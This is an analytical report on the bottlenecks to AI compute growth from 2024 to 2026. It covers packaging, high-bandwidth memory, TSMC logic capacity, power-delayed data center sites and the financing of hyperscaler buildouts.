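Packaging was the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. That capacity was growing quickly, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI uses.

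At the midpoints, packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. The compute in chips sold grew at a similar rate, and better chips probably account for the difference in 2025. Limited packaging capacity could therefore explain much of the slowdown from 2023 without a power shortage.

Memory became the scarcest component during 2025. The same four companies used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory the world produced in the second half of the year. China had been a major buyer, with Samsung shipping an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024 alone. After new U.S. export controls cut China off, the four U.S. companies quickly bought the supply it could no longer buy.

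All three major memory makers have effectively sold out, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three, and for the machines that print the chips. Buyers do this when they expect a long shortage. AI companies similarly pay utilities for substations and order turbines years in advance.

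Spending on memory is weaker evidence of what has limited AI computing. Memory rose from 52% of the four companies' spending on chip components at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, partly because newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

Chip supply probably limited sales in 2025, as IDC says, but memory and packaging were scarcer than logic. The four companies used more than 90% of the world's packaging and high-bandwidth memory that year but only about 12% of its advanced logic, and they could outbid the makers of phones and PCs when they needed more logic. Smith and colleagues, on IDC's advice, instead attribute the shortage to logic dies. IDC assumes that this shortage will hold back future shipments, since manufacturers will ship fewer GPUs if each new one contains more silicon.

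Outbidding other customers works only while AI's share of the supply is small. If AI's use of advanced logic doubled every year and total supply stayed the same, its share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 96% in 2028. Supply is growing, so the actual shortage should be milder, but it has already begun. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that by September 2026, TSMC was short of packaging and of capacity in its two most advanced manufacturing processes. In late November, advanced capacity was still short of demand, according to *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

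New chip factories, like power plants, take time to bring into operation. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory by January 2026 but did not expect high-volume production there until the second half of 2027.

### What companies have told investors

TSMC has an unusually strong reason to find out whether its customers have enough power, because it would lose billions of dollars if it built factories for chips they couldn't run. The company planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and in January of that year its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that he was "very nervous" about whether demand was real.

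When an analyst then asked about electricity for data centers, Wei replied that a cloud company had told him it began work on its power supply five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei said TSMC had also looked into supplies of turbines, racks and cooling systems, and they were fine so far.

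Customers who want more chips have a reason to tell TSMC that chips are the problem. The claim about early planning is plausible for large cloud companies, which would have been securing sites for their ordinary business in 2020 or 2021. AI developers that started building only after ChatGPT appeared could not have had that head start.

A few months earlier, Nadella had complained that Microsoft lacked buildings with power, which is hard to reconcile with Wei's account. As one of the largest cloud companies, Microsoft should have been among the early planners, though it may have planned well and still underestimated the boom. Musk also disagreed with Wei's customer, naming power as the limiting factor in the same month as TSMC's call.

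By June, Wei was less relaxed about power. *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (Chen, 2026) reports that he listed it as a bottleneck, along with chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers. He still acknowledged that customers wanted more chips than TSMC could make. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," he said (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

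TSMC sent a team to the United States to check on power supplies and data center construction. In October, it told investors that after allowing for both, and for customers' finances, it still estimated that demand exceeded its supply, and it expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Asian chip stocks were falling sharply, so TSMC had a reason to sound confident, but it was also risking its own money, having raised its planned investment for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

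This is good evidence that chips were scarce in late 2026, and that TSMC did not expect a lack of power to end the chip shortage within a year. It is weaker evidence that every chip was running, because customers might buy chips months before they can use them.

### How much capacity power has delayed

The newsletter Fintech Brainfood cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50% of the large data centers due to open this year will be late. It also reports that far less compute has come online than companies have bought. Some of that gap would exist even without delays, because chips take time to install. As reported, the estimate does not distinguish power delays from construction delays or include how long the delays will last.

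If 30 to 50% of the compute sold was delayed by an extra six months and the rest arrived on time, the formula for delayed chips implies that running compute would be 11 to 19% lower. The delay would be a serious loss for the companies involved, but on its own would set the industry back by only about two to three months.

Few named cases clearly blame power, and even fewer come with both a size and a length of delay.

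| Site | Capacity | Missing power | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 150 MW from the grid | Grid connection | Generators powered its chips for about eight months |
| Vantage, Virginia | 132 MW of turbines | Grid connection, for many years | Opened on its own turbines |
| Nebius, New Jersey | 400 MW gas plant | Air permit | Threatens seven of nine stages |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 1,750 MW of IT capacity | Gas pipeline | Likely to miss its 2027 opening |
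| Microsoft | Not disclosed | Powered buildings | Chips possibly in storage |

At the first two sites, grid power arrived late for about 280 MW, but on-site power prevented most of the delay. The two sites with threatened delays total roughly 2.1 GW, although that figure adds a power plant's output to a computing load. Both have had trouble with on-site power rather than the grid.

The New Mexico campus could be delayed by a year or much less, depending on how many of its buildings open before the last one. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach full size in 2028, but the missed 2027 date was for its opening.

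In Smith and colleagues' reference case, interconnection capacity grows by an average of 17.4 GW a year from 2024 to 2030. The two threatened sites' capacity is about an eighth of one year's growth. The total late capacity is probably higher, because companies rarely explain why a site is late and often don't announce an opening date.

The gap between announced and operating capacity is a much worse measure of delay. A September article on how financing had grown faster than the grid (FXStreet, 2026) compared 148 GW of announced capacity with 12 GW in operation. Most of the other 136 GW was not late, because its opening date had not arrived or its developer had never made a firm commitment.

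A project should count as delayed by power only if it had a customer, money and a construction schedule, and the rest of the site was ready before the electricity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) describes the kind of record needed to count such projects. Uptime tracks more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 MW and compares each one's progress with its original plan. North America accounts for 80% of the power in the plans announced in 2025, and developers of the largest campuses intend to build their own off-grid supply. Many of those projects are too new to have missed a deadline.

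### Whether money has run short

Lenders have so far been willing to finance very large projects. In the August 2026 study of Anthropic's buildout, Hutcheson describes $34.5 billion of debt for more than 1 GW of TPUs and another $15.2 billion for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise.

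The debt without Broadcom's support pays 8.5% interest, while the largest supported part, $24 billion, pays 5.75%. At 8.5%, that $24 billion would have cost another $660 million a year, slightly more than the added cost if the electricity price for a 1 GW site doubled from $60 to $120 per MWh. The $660 million overstates the value of Broadcom's support, because holders of the supported debt are also repaid first. A developer might be able to afford 8.5%, but the deal doesn't show that investors would have lent all $34.5 billion at that rate without Broadcom's support.

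Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW of computing by the end of 2028, which will be harder than financing the first deal. At that deal's price per gigawatt, the chips for 20 GW would cost up to $690 billion.

Even at the largest companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, infrastructure spending is rising by about 70% a year while operating cash flow is rising by about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continue, cash flow will cover only 72% of spending a year after that, and the companies will have to fund the rest by borrowing, selling shares or using their reserves.

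That is a large change in how the five companies pay for data centers, and the BIS, an international organization of central banks, also describes a shift from cash flow to debt. But the companies are not yet short of money. All five are profitable, and most had begun to raise outside funds before the crossover. Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares. If the companies were short of money, chip makers would have unsold stock, but in late 2026 chip makers could not meet demand.

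Smaller companies that rent out computing may already be short of money, judging by The Information's panel with Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Power delays may cause part of that shortage because, according to FXStreet, lenders now examine a project's place in the connection queue and its power delivery date more closely than anything else. A developer with a late connection earns no rent while interest and construction costs rise. If a bank refuses to lend for that reason, the project fails for lack of money, even though an earlier connection would have saved it.

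### Shortages at different companies

The tightest input has varied between companies even within a single year.

| Company | When | Input that appeared tightest |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2024 to 2026 | Grid power |
| Microsoft | Late 2025 | Finished buildings with power |
| Large cloud company quoted by Wei | January 2026 | Chips |
| DeepSeek | 2026 | Chips from Huawei |
| Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda | Undated panel | Money |

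A company's age and business explain some of this. Large cloud companies had sites and grid connections before the AI boom, while xAI had to find power within months for its first data center. Anthropic avoided this problem by using sites that other companies controlled. Three of the five developers in Hutcheson's study (TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8) started out in cryptocurrency mining, which also needs large power connections. Hutcheson lists those connections, permits and completed grid studies among the scarce assets that make a powered site valuable.

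Renting also lets capacity move to whoever needs it most. Anthropic now uses Colossus 1, which xAI built for its own models. One company's shortage of powered sites therefore does not mean the whole industry is short, since another company may have capacity to rent. Renting cannot relieve a shortage of memory or advanced logic chips in the same way, because every large buyer depends on the same few manufacturers.
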